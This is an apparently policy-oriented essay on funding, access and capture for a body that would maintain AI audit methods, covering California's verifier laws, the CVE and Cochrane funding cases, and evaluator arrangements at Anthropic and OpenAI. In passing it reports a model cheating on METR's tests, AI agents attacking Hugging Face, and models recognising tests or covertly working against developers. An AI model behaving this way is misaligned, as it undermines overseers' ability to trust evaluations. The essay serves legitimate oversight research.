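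Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026) lists the official title as "Independent verification organizations", which no longer mentions the commission. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the state's Government Operations Agency will direct the voluntary scheme from January. The agency will set requirements for verifiers' expertise, methods and independence, and convene working groups to help identify safety standards.

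The agency will therefore decide who qualifies as an official verifier and will considerably influence which methods count as credible. Its working groups could become a maintainer if they had permanent staff, published their reasons and revised their advice as faults emerged. If they meet for a few months and issue a single list, California will have another fixed standard.

AB 1405, a second law that Newsom signed that day, covers ordinary AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), from January 2029 anyone who offers audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register with the agency. Auditors must file a procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those from ISO, NIST and national auditing bodies. They may therefore have to choose among standards that conflict or leave gaps.

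The law's independence rules are more definite. An auditor may not assign anyone to an audit who had major responsibility for its subject at the same company during the previous 12 months. The checklist in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, has no question about such prior work. Auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. A maintainer would find these files very useful but would need permission to read them.

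Neither law requires developers to have an audit, although an audit may help them defend themselves in court. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. A maintainer can reduce this problem by changing the tests when companies learn to pass them without becoming safer.

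On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked an expert group to advise by November on whether developers must accept evaluators inside their companies and whether California should define an adequate audit. According to Mondaq, the order also raised the possibility of a government-verified "kill switch" for AI. Such a switch would strengthen a regulator, but someone would still have to write and revise the definition of an adequate audit.

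Congress could settle the matter nationally. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into federal law and has support from Republican representative Jay Obernolte. In September, Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote. A federal law that required tests without naming a body to revise the methods would repeat the problem that Manheim and colleagues describe.

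If an AI audit board had existed in June 2026, METR could have sent it the three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the board's staff could have told auditors within days to report all three without a headline figure. The board would have needed a legal right to see OpenAI's logs to check the cheating for itself. Its members would then have had to choose a permanent scoring rule much faster than the PCAOB usually replaces a standard.

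## Who should pay for the knowledge base

An audit standards board, like every other candidate, would need annual funding from payers with no stake in which test methods it chooses. Few payers meet both conditions. AI developers could afford to pay for decades, but they gain when a test makes their models look safe. A charitable foundation may have no stake in the methods, but its trustees can decide to fund another cause instead.

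People who propose levies or pooled funds worry most that a maintainer will run out of money, so they would accept developers' money under strict conditions. METR refuses AI companies' money altogether. The two sides disagree about whether running out of money is worse than relying on developers for it, and the answer depends partly on how much the work would cost.

### Six sources of money

The table shows who could cut the maintainer's funding if it withdrew a test that a powerful company or official likes, and what each payer could ask for in return for continuing to pay.

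| Source | Who can cut it | What the payer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Government budget | The legislature, or the agency that manages the contract | New priorities, and control over what the maintainer publishes |
| Levy | The legislature that imposed it | A lower rate, by lobbying the legislature |
| Philanthropy | Each donor, usually when a grant ends | Work on the subjects the donor cares about |
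| Membership dues | Members, by leaving | Votes, and methods that members find convenient |
| Sales of standards or certificates | Customers, by not buying | Little directly, but sales reward paywalls and easy exams |
| Fees from audited companies | The company, when the contract ends | A say over scope, confidentiality and publication |

In theory, a levy is the best of the six funding options, because a company must pay it even after a decision that hurts the company. But only a legislature can create a levy, and Congress nearly abolished the one that funds the PCAOB.

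Dues and sales come from many small payers, who are unlikely to leave all at once over one scoring rule. A maintainer could safely sell training and exams. ISO sells its standards, but a maintainer should not sell the record itself, because auditors who had not paid might keep using a broken test without knowing it was broken.

Donors can have interests too. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) lists AVERI's early funders, including Fathom, which promoted California's law on private verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer sees auditing as a way to check compliance with standards it is writing. The gift is not improper, but if AVERI maintained the knowledge base, it would have to decide whether to include its donor's standards.

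Fees from the audited company carry the most obvious risk. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the two firms have other business to protect.

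A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can argue that it meets this test because it is large enough to survive the loss of one client, but a maintainer with 30 staff and a single contract could not.

### The near-lapse of the CVE list

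The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw its own identifier, so that security researchers, software companies and officials know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, runs the list under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Like the proposed AI record, the list is free to use, many organisations contribute to it, and its value depends on everyone using the same version.

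On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the list's board that its contract would expire the next day. Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, predicted damage to national vulnerability databases, security tools, responses to attacks and critical infrastructure. MITRE said the website would stay online but that it would add no new flaws after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). The old entries would have been safe, but new flaws would have had no agreed name, and the list would have become less useful every day.

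CISA extended the contract hours before it expired. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that the government had an option to continue it until 16 March 2026. CISA used the option, which gave the programme another 11 months, but didn't answer questions about what would happen afterwards.

Several replacements appeared almost at once. Some members of the CVE board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme. The foundation said in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) that running the list as a US government initiative had helped it grow but had long caused concern. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched a decentralised system for identifying flaws, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE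 Foundation after MITRE crisis*. The EU opened its own vulnerability database, which a 2022 law already required, and private firms reserved blocks of CVE numbers to keep assigning them.

These efforts made a complete halt less likely, but if three organisations had each given the same flaw its own number, users would have needed a fourth list to match the numbers. Copies of an AI audit record could diverge in the same way if its maintainer lost its funding. Two successors might choose different rules for scoring runs in which a model cheated, and a developer could then pick an auditor whose rule gave its model a better score. A fallback plan should therefore name one successor.

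The US government still pays for the CVE list. Brumfield reports in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract to remove the approaching expiry date. Unnamed sources told her that the programme appears to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. According to a copy of the report on longform.social, public minutes show that the CVE board was told in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March". CISA's acting director described the programme as fully funded.

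The new arrangement is steadier, but it still depends on one government. Even board members can't see the full contract, according to daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, a summary of the same report. They therefore have to take CISA's word for how long the money will last. In *Strengthening the CVE Program*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, asks for more international cooperation because the list relies so heavily on American money and oversight. Policy has since moved towards more control by CISA. In June 2026, DiMolfetta's (2026) *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* reported a plan to write the agency's role into law through the 2027 defence bill. By November, CISA had a new framework for the programme, according to O'Flaherty's (2026) *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*.

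Money may never have been the main difficulty. Energy Central's commentary *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* claims that the CVE Foundation had lined up more than enough funding to take over the contract, and that CISA campaigned to keep it. If these unconfirmed claims are true, the CVE list had another payer available and stayed with CISA because the agency did not want to give it up.

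### Cochrane's UK review groups

Unlike the CVE list, part of Cochrane lost its funding. Cochrane is an international charity whose researchers write systematic reviews, which combine the evidence from many studies to answer a medical question. It publishes these reviews in dated versions, and authors are supposed to revise them when important new trials appear. Cochrane doesn't accept funding for its reviews from drug companies or others with a commercial interest in the results, so it depends heavily on public funders and charities.

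For many years the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) paid the core costs of Cochrane's UK editorial groups. Each group looked after the reviews on one subject, such as skin disease or childbirth. Its staff helped authors search for trials, edited their drafts and kept track of which reviews needed an update. In 2021 the NIHR announced that it would end this funding in March 2023.

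Most of the UK groups then closed. Cochrane moved much of their editorial work to a central service, and the existing reviews stayed online. But many reviews lost the staff who had watched for new trials and pressed authors to respond to them. A review's updates now depend much more on whether its authors can win a grant specifically for it. The review of e-cigarettes as a way to stop smoking won such a grant. The charity Cancer Research UK supports the review, and its authors search for new studies every month.

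Medical reviews can go out of date quickly. In 2007 Kaveh Shojania and colleagues studied 100 systematic reviews to see how soon new evidence made an update necessary. Such evidence had appeared by publication for 7 per cent of them, and within two years for 23 per cent. Half of the reviews lasted at least five and a half years. Test methods for frontier models probably age faster, because the models change every few months.

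Cochrane had struggled for years to keep its reviews current before NIHR funding ended, so the loss of funding doesn't explain every late update. It had already replaced its general aim of updating each review every two years with case-by-case decisions. Nobody appears to have measured how many updates the closures delayed or prevented. The case is better evidence of how funders behave, because the NIHR continued to pay for reviews after 2023 but stopped paying for the groups that maintained whole collections. Donors might treat an AI audit record in the same way. Several would probably pay for new guidance on testing for biological weapons skills, and few for someone to recheck the rules on keeping logs.

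Cochrane also earns money from subscriptions to its online library, but this income mainly supports the central organisation and didn't save the UK groups. A maintainer with several funding sources could have the same problem if each source paid for a different part of its work. It would be safer to pay the core staff from the most reliable source and use grants for extra projects.

### Developers pay but do not choose

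*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund that developers would pay into without choosing who receives the money. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which includes data centres and chips. For companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion, this comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million each. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to the average fee a large American company pays for its financial audit.

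An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. Contributions would rise automatically as developers spent more. Assessors could not work with one company indefinitely, and they would have a protected way to report attempts to interfere. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing consortium, bring the first contributors together and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran that fund at first but no longer does, so a new fund's founding rules should specify who may run it and how that can change.

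The plan pays for assessments of particular models, but it would also need something like a knowledge base, because the fund would keep a set of approved evaluation methods and revise them as the technology changed. If the fund's managers maintained this set, the people in charge of the developers' money would also choose the tests. A separate maintainer could do it instead and receive a fixed share of the fund.

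Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants governments to contribute as well as companies. Like Scholl, she fears that audits could otherwise repeat the failures of the credit rating agencies, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Public money would keep a pooled fund running if one developer left, although legislators could cut the public share. It would also give governments a reason to check how the fund spent the rest of its money.

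Anthropic supports the general idea. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that, when Anthropic announced the agreement, it said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Stanciuc reports that Anthropic is paying directly for now because neither source exists. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. This support is useful because Anthropic would have to contribute, but it would mean more if the company offered a specific yearly sum and said who should control it.

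A voluntary pool has two weaknesses. First, a developer can leave it, although it would have to do so openly and could not punish one assessor without withdrawing from all of them. Second, and more important for a knowledge base, contributors could put pressure on the maintainer. A fund for assessors can divide its money among many groups, so no contributor can easily pressure one of them. A fund for a maintainer would pay the same institution every year, and contributors who disliked the maintainer's decisions could ask the fund to reduce the grant.

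The fund could limit this pressure by setting the maintainer's grant by formula for several years at a time and having no say over its methods. Contributors could sign contracts for the same period. The maintainer should also build a reserve of about a year's spending, since users of the CVE list had roughly one day's warning that its funding might lapse.

### The cost of thirty people

AVERI's budget gives a rough idea of what a maintainer would cost. Kahn reports that at its launch in January 2026, AVERI was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $460,000 per person per year for salaries and other running costs. At the same rate, a maintainer with 30 people would cost about $13.9 million a year.

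The developers' revenue is harder to establish, because the available figures are unaudited and come partly from unnamed sources. They are also run rates, which assume that a recent period's revenue will continue for a year. Anthropic's run rate reportedly exceeded $65 billion at the end of July (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*), and OpenAI's reportedly exceeded $40 billion in August (The Business Times, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Together they come to about $105 billion.

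A maintainer would need more engineers, secure systems and computing than AVERI, which is a think tank. The second and third rows of the table therefore assume higher costs to test the result.

| Illustrative maintainer with 30 people | Cost per year | Share of $105 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AVERI's cost per person | $13.9 million | 0.013% |
| Twice AVERI's cost per person | $27.9 million | 0.027% |
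| Twice the cost per person, plus $20 million for computing | $47.9 million | 0.046% |

At AVERI's rate, the two companies would earn the maintainer's yearly budget in about 70 minutes. Even if they earned half as much as estimated, the most expensive version would cost less than a tenth of 1 per cent of their revenue. A later report by Axios put OpenAI's revenue much higher, at nearly $70 billion a year, which would make every share in the table smaller.

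The cost matters much more to payers without a commercial interest. Even the cheapest version would exceed CAISI's whole allocation of $10 million. When AVERI launched, it had raised only $7.5 million of its two-year goal of $13 million. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that for evaluators "the problem, as always, is money", in a story that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Evaluators need enough people to examine one new model after another, but a maintainer can be much smaller because thousands of audits can use the same record.

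Developers are already willing to spend far more than this on outside scrutiny. The $1 billion Anthropic is expected to spend on its work with Accenture averages $200 million a year, enough for about fourteen maintainers at AVERI's rate. But developers have been less willing to give up control. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control over what outside evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it kept the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve whole reports.

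Anthropic has since offered METR better terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR can publish without approval and may publicly challenge any redactions, while evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier still need permission to publish. METR covers its own costs, but Anthropic attributes the difference in terms to how well it knows each evaluator. The difference therefore doesn't show that developers who fund an evaluator get a veto over what it publishes.

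A maintainer couldn't work on the lowest tier's terms, no matter who funded it, because it would need a developer's permission to tell auditors that a test had failed. So for the richest developers, control is a bigger obstacle than cost. They could easily pay for the whole record, but it would be credible only if they gave up the power to choose the maintainer, approve its text and withdraw funding after a decision they disliked. A levy would remove those powers by law, while a pooled fund would work only if developers agreed to give them up.

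## How much access to frontier models the maintainer needs

A developer with no control over the maintainer's funding could still decide what the maintainer sees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that frontier companies hold most of the data, logs and models that evaluations require. They therefore largely decide what outsiders test, who tests it and what becomes public.

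People disagree about how much access to frontier models the maintainer itself needs. Some think that only a body able to run the models and read the logs can judge an audit method, because otherwise it has to take the word of auditors and developers. Taylor, who set up the US government's AI centre, leans towards this view in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). He calls for public, standardised testing tools in the places where AI is developed, for use during development.

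Others think it is enough for auditors to have access and report what they learn. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, gives some reasons to trust such reports. Outside researchers far outnumber any developer's own evaluators, bring more varied expertise and can respond quickly to new problems. Relying on their reports works best for models that anyone can use. Few outsiders can test an unreleased model, so the maintainer might have only one auditor's report of a fault and no other to compare it with.

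### Models, company records and auditors' failures

A maintainer could want access to models, to a developer's records and staff, or to auditors' unpublished work, though both sides tend to treat these as a single thing. With access to a model, the maintainer could repeat a test. From records and staff, it could learn about internal incidents, training data and the developer's own tests. Auditors' unpublished work includes hidden test questions, logs of failed runs, abandoned methods and the terms of their contracts.

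An evaluator can learn a lot without using a model. For a 2025 review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The maintainer's tasks need different combinations of the three.

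| Task | Models | Developer's records and staff | Auditors' unpublished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a reported fault in a test | Often, though an open model may do | Sometimes, for evidence the auditor lacks | Yes, for logs and test code |
| Choose a scoring rule | Useful for trying out the options | Rarely | Yes, to see how each option changes past results |
| Decide what evidence auditors should demand | No | Yes, to learn which records exist | Yes, to learn which requests developers refused |
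| Write independence rules | No | No | Yes, for contracts and confidentiality terms |
| Withdraw a method | Sometimes, to confirm that it fails | Sometimes, to learn whether a new model design breaks it | Yes, to find out who relies on it |

Every task in the table requires access to auditors' unpublished work, which gets much less public attention than access to models. Only a few tasks need a developer's internal records, and the maintainer could often get those through an auditor who already works there.

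The maintainer still needs some model access. If an evaluator and a developer disagree about whether a test works, the maintainer should be able to repeat the test or appoint someone else to do so. The maintainer would have needed OpenAI's raw reasoning text to check whether METR had classified GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating correctly, but it could have compared the three scoring rules using METR's logs alone.

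### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors' access also determines how much confidence their results deserve. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which should stop readers from mistaking a brief check based on the company's own information for a deep investigation.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
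| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Yes, as the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted and examines more of its systems and processes | More than at AAL-2, but serious deception remains possible | No |
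| AAL-4 | Has enough access and checks to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI. Their levels describe how strong an audit's evidence is, so an AAL-2 audit may reach a worse verdict on a company than an AAL-1 audit.

A conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes. Brundage and colleagues want periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes constantly. Each finding should list its assumptions and expire when an important one no longer holds.

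A maintainer could label each test method with the lowest AAL at which it works. For example, an auditor who sees only a model's final answers can't use a method that depends on reading its reasoning. Today's audits would supply evidence for entries at AAL-1 and, increasingly, AAL-2. For the two higher levels, the maintainer would have to wait for the pilot audits that Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to host.

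### The September letter

Deeper access usually means putting evaluators inside the company. Nuclear power and some other industries have long used on-site inspections, but most outside evaluators of frontier AI had not seen developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). In September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, the heads of several AI companies said they wanted to change this.

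The AI Evaluator Forum responded on 18 September with its open letter on embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation groups. They set five minimum conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Frontier companies don't own or govern them or have other significant business with them.
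- **Different viewpoints.** Each company hosts several evaluators with relevant expertise and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies limit confidentiality agreements and let evaluators speak freely to the board.
- **Protection from retaliation.** A company can't punish an unflattering result with a lawsuit, and the evaluator's funding continues.
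- **Access.** Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do similar work, and can talk to staff one to one. Customers' and other third parties' sensitive data may stay closed.

The transparency condition would help a shared knowledge base most. It lets a company delay publication only for a limited time, and remove material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. But a company could still describe much useful test evidence as intellectual property.

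The signatories also want evaluators to be able to talk to "other privileged oversight bodies". A maintainer might qualify, but only if contracts named it. Otherwise an evaluator could tell the developer's board, but not auditors at other companies, that a test had failed.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced the deepest access arrangement so far on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

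Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose to invite METR.

Like METR, evaluators in the middle of Anthropic's three tiers can publish without approval. Anthropic may still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction but can't reveal what was removed. If METR found a broken test, it could warn other auditors, but a maintainer might not get the evidence it needed to check the warning. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. That will depend partly on how Anthropic responds when METR publicly objects to a redaction.

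The exception for model architecture may cause particular trouble. Many current methods rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes safety researchers' concern that new architectures could make models more capable but harder to understand. If a new model did more of its reasoning without words, every test that relied on written reasoning would become weaker. Anthropic says details of its architectures have a high risk of leaking, which is a reasonable worry. But a developer could keep the design secret and still tell the maintainer that these tests no longer worked.

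### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI had already let researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research examine records of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. On 16 November it signed agreements for the first phase of a broader assessment programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI promised the assessors access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

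| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview and may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
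| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers it can see |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms of Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

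A stricter rule covers conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that an internal test had been giving false results for months, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof before telling anyone else. If OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it will also hold back some of the early warnings that a maintainer most needs.

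Transluce's job is the closest to a maintainer's because it judges a developer's tests as well as the developer's models. Transluce has six weeks for this, and it and OpenAI intend to spend about eight more on deeper work in early 2027. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it should negotiate the right to describe a faulty test without naming the model that exposed the fault.

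Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the research teams, and that it offers each group different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. thezvi notes that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He still thinks the assessors are good choices and the work is worthwhile. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it would be fairer to judge it by whether later agreements widen access.

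### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, without giving details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property.

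OpenAI rejects their account. It said in a statement that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it remained committed to outside evaluation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, and that some of them had used disappearing messages. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

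The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI or the researchers it fired are right. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, expects the firings to discourage other employees from speaking, and the researchers make the same complaint. Employees may become cautious even if OpenAI was justified, because they can't tell which conduct OpenAI found unacceptable. Formal access to staff is much less useful to an evaluator if those staff fear that a frank answer could get them fired. Contracts should therefore include a written list of what employees may discuss with evaluators, and name a person who can quickly answer questions about unclear cases.

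### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make outside evaluators' results useful now that leading companies have promised them access. The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the difference between access and evidence. Mother Jones reports that the outside team had three people and a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More access would have increased the amount of material without improving the team's ability to analyze it.

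Access helps with some problems. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need "white-box" access to a model's internal workings because models can recognise tests. But evaluators also need to know how to interpret what they find there. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about a model outside the specific settings of the test. A maintainer could help by recording which kinds of internal evidence have correctly predicted a model's behaviour and which have misled evaluators.

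Even good evidence may lead to no visible action. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public signs that companies and governments had acted on outside evaluations. They identified 1,120 findings in 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation groups, covering March 2023 to August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were unfavourable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

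Casper and colleagues judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a particular measure, such as changing the model or adding a safeguard, and publicly credited the finding. They found that 40 of the 211 findings had some effect on government policy, and only one led to binding action.

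The study measures what companies disclose, so it can't show how many findings they ignored. A developer may fix a problem quietly to avoid embarrassment or to hide a weakness from attackers. It may also already have been working on a fix and see no reason to credit the evaluator. Either way, the missing response is a problem for a maintainer, because auditors can't tell a good test from a false alarm unless the developer discloses a fix or explains why the finding was mistaken.

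Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, based on those in industries such as food, energy and finance. A maintainer could adopt a small part of this by asking the developer to accept or dispute each reported fault by a deadline, then publishing the answer or noting that the developer didn't reply.

### What goes in the restricted annex

Much of what auditors learn can be public. Developers sometimes publish general lessons themselves, as OpenAI did in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The maintainer should also publish a plain description of each confirmed fault, and put in the annex only the details that would help an attacker or spoil a test. Raw logs may also belong there if they contain a developer's trade secrets.

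These materials need to be kept from different people. The public shouldn't see instructions for defeating a safeguard, but the developer needs them to repair its model. Hidden test questions must be kept from the developer as well. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that discussions of access have mostly concerned developers' security and neglected evaluators' privacy, and that evaluation results can be hard to trust without that privacy. A developer that runs the test on its own servers, for instance, may be able to record every question. If the annex had a single list of approved readers, some of them would therefore see material that should be kept from them.

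No candidate is clearly suited to hold all of the material. Government institutes are best equipped to guard dangerous biological and cyber material. A developer consortium shouldn't hold hidden tests, because its members could train their models on them. Nonprofits would have to improve their security before holding sensitive material. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026 in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a central store of exploits would be a much more attractive target.

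Dividing the annex would be safer. A government laboratory could keep the most dangerous material, and evaluators could keep their own hidden questions. The maintainer would hold an index of what existed, who had checked it and which public entries relied on it. The maintainer could also store a digital fingerprint of each hidden test, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It could then confirm later that the evaluator had not swapped the questions.

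The index would stay nearly empty if confidentiality agreements stopped evaluators from contributing to it. Each agreement should let an evaluator report a faulty test to the maintainer in confidence, with the relevant logs, without first asking the developer. The developer could still ask the maintainer to keep trade secrets out of the public version. These reports would give the maintainer much of the evidence it needs without requiring it to place staff at every company.

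## How maintainers are captured and which safeguards work

Even a maintainer with secure funding and good evidence could gradually come to favour the companies whose models auditors test. People who worry about this disagree about the main cause. Scholl stresses money, because before the 2008 crisis banks paid the agencies that rated their products and could take their business elsewhere. If money is the main cause, a levy or a pooled fund would remove most of the danger. Others point out that an institution may also depend on developers for expertise, future jobs and access to models, and on politicians for its legal existence. It could then lose its independence even if no developer paid it, so its founders would also need rules on who votes, where staff may work next and how outsiders can check its decisions.

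### Stigler, Carpenter and Moss

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of capture in 1971. A few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, while it costs each member of the public too little to be worth fighting. Stigler therefore expected industries to win control of their regulators and use them to keep out competitors, for example through licences. An AI audit maintainer captured this way might require tests so expensive that only the largest developers could afford them.

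In 2013 Daniel Carpenter and David Moss published *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection of studies that paid more attention than earlier work to industries that weaken rules. Carpenter calls this "corrosive capture". He sets a high standard for proving capture. A critic has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's actions plausibly caused the move. A scoring rule that pleases OpenAI would not be enough to prove capture, because the rule might also be correct.

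*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists several features of AI that make capture more likely: fast technical change, companies that know much more than their regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the dominant companies.

Groups other than developers also have an interest in the rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from schools, healthcare, finance, lawyers and media companies, whose business AI threatens. A profession afraid of losing work might press a maintainer to adopt a test on which models do badly. The same paper claims that large technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors. If so, weak tests are a bigger worry than tests so expensive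 that they keep competitors out.

### What capture would look like in the record

Capture through funding is the easiest kind to understand. A maintainer that expects its largest funder to object to a change may keep postponing it. Auditors would then see a failed method still in the knowledge base, with a fault report that had been in the log for a year without a decision.

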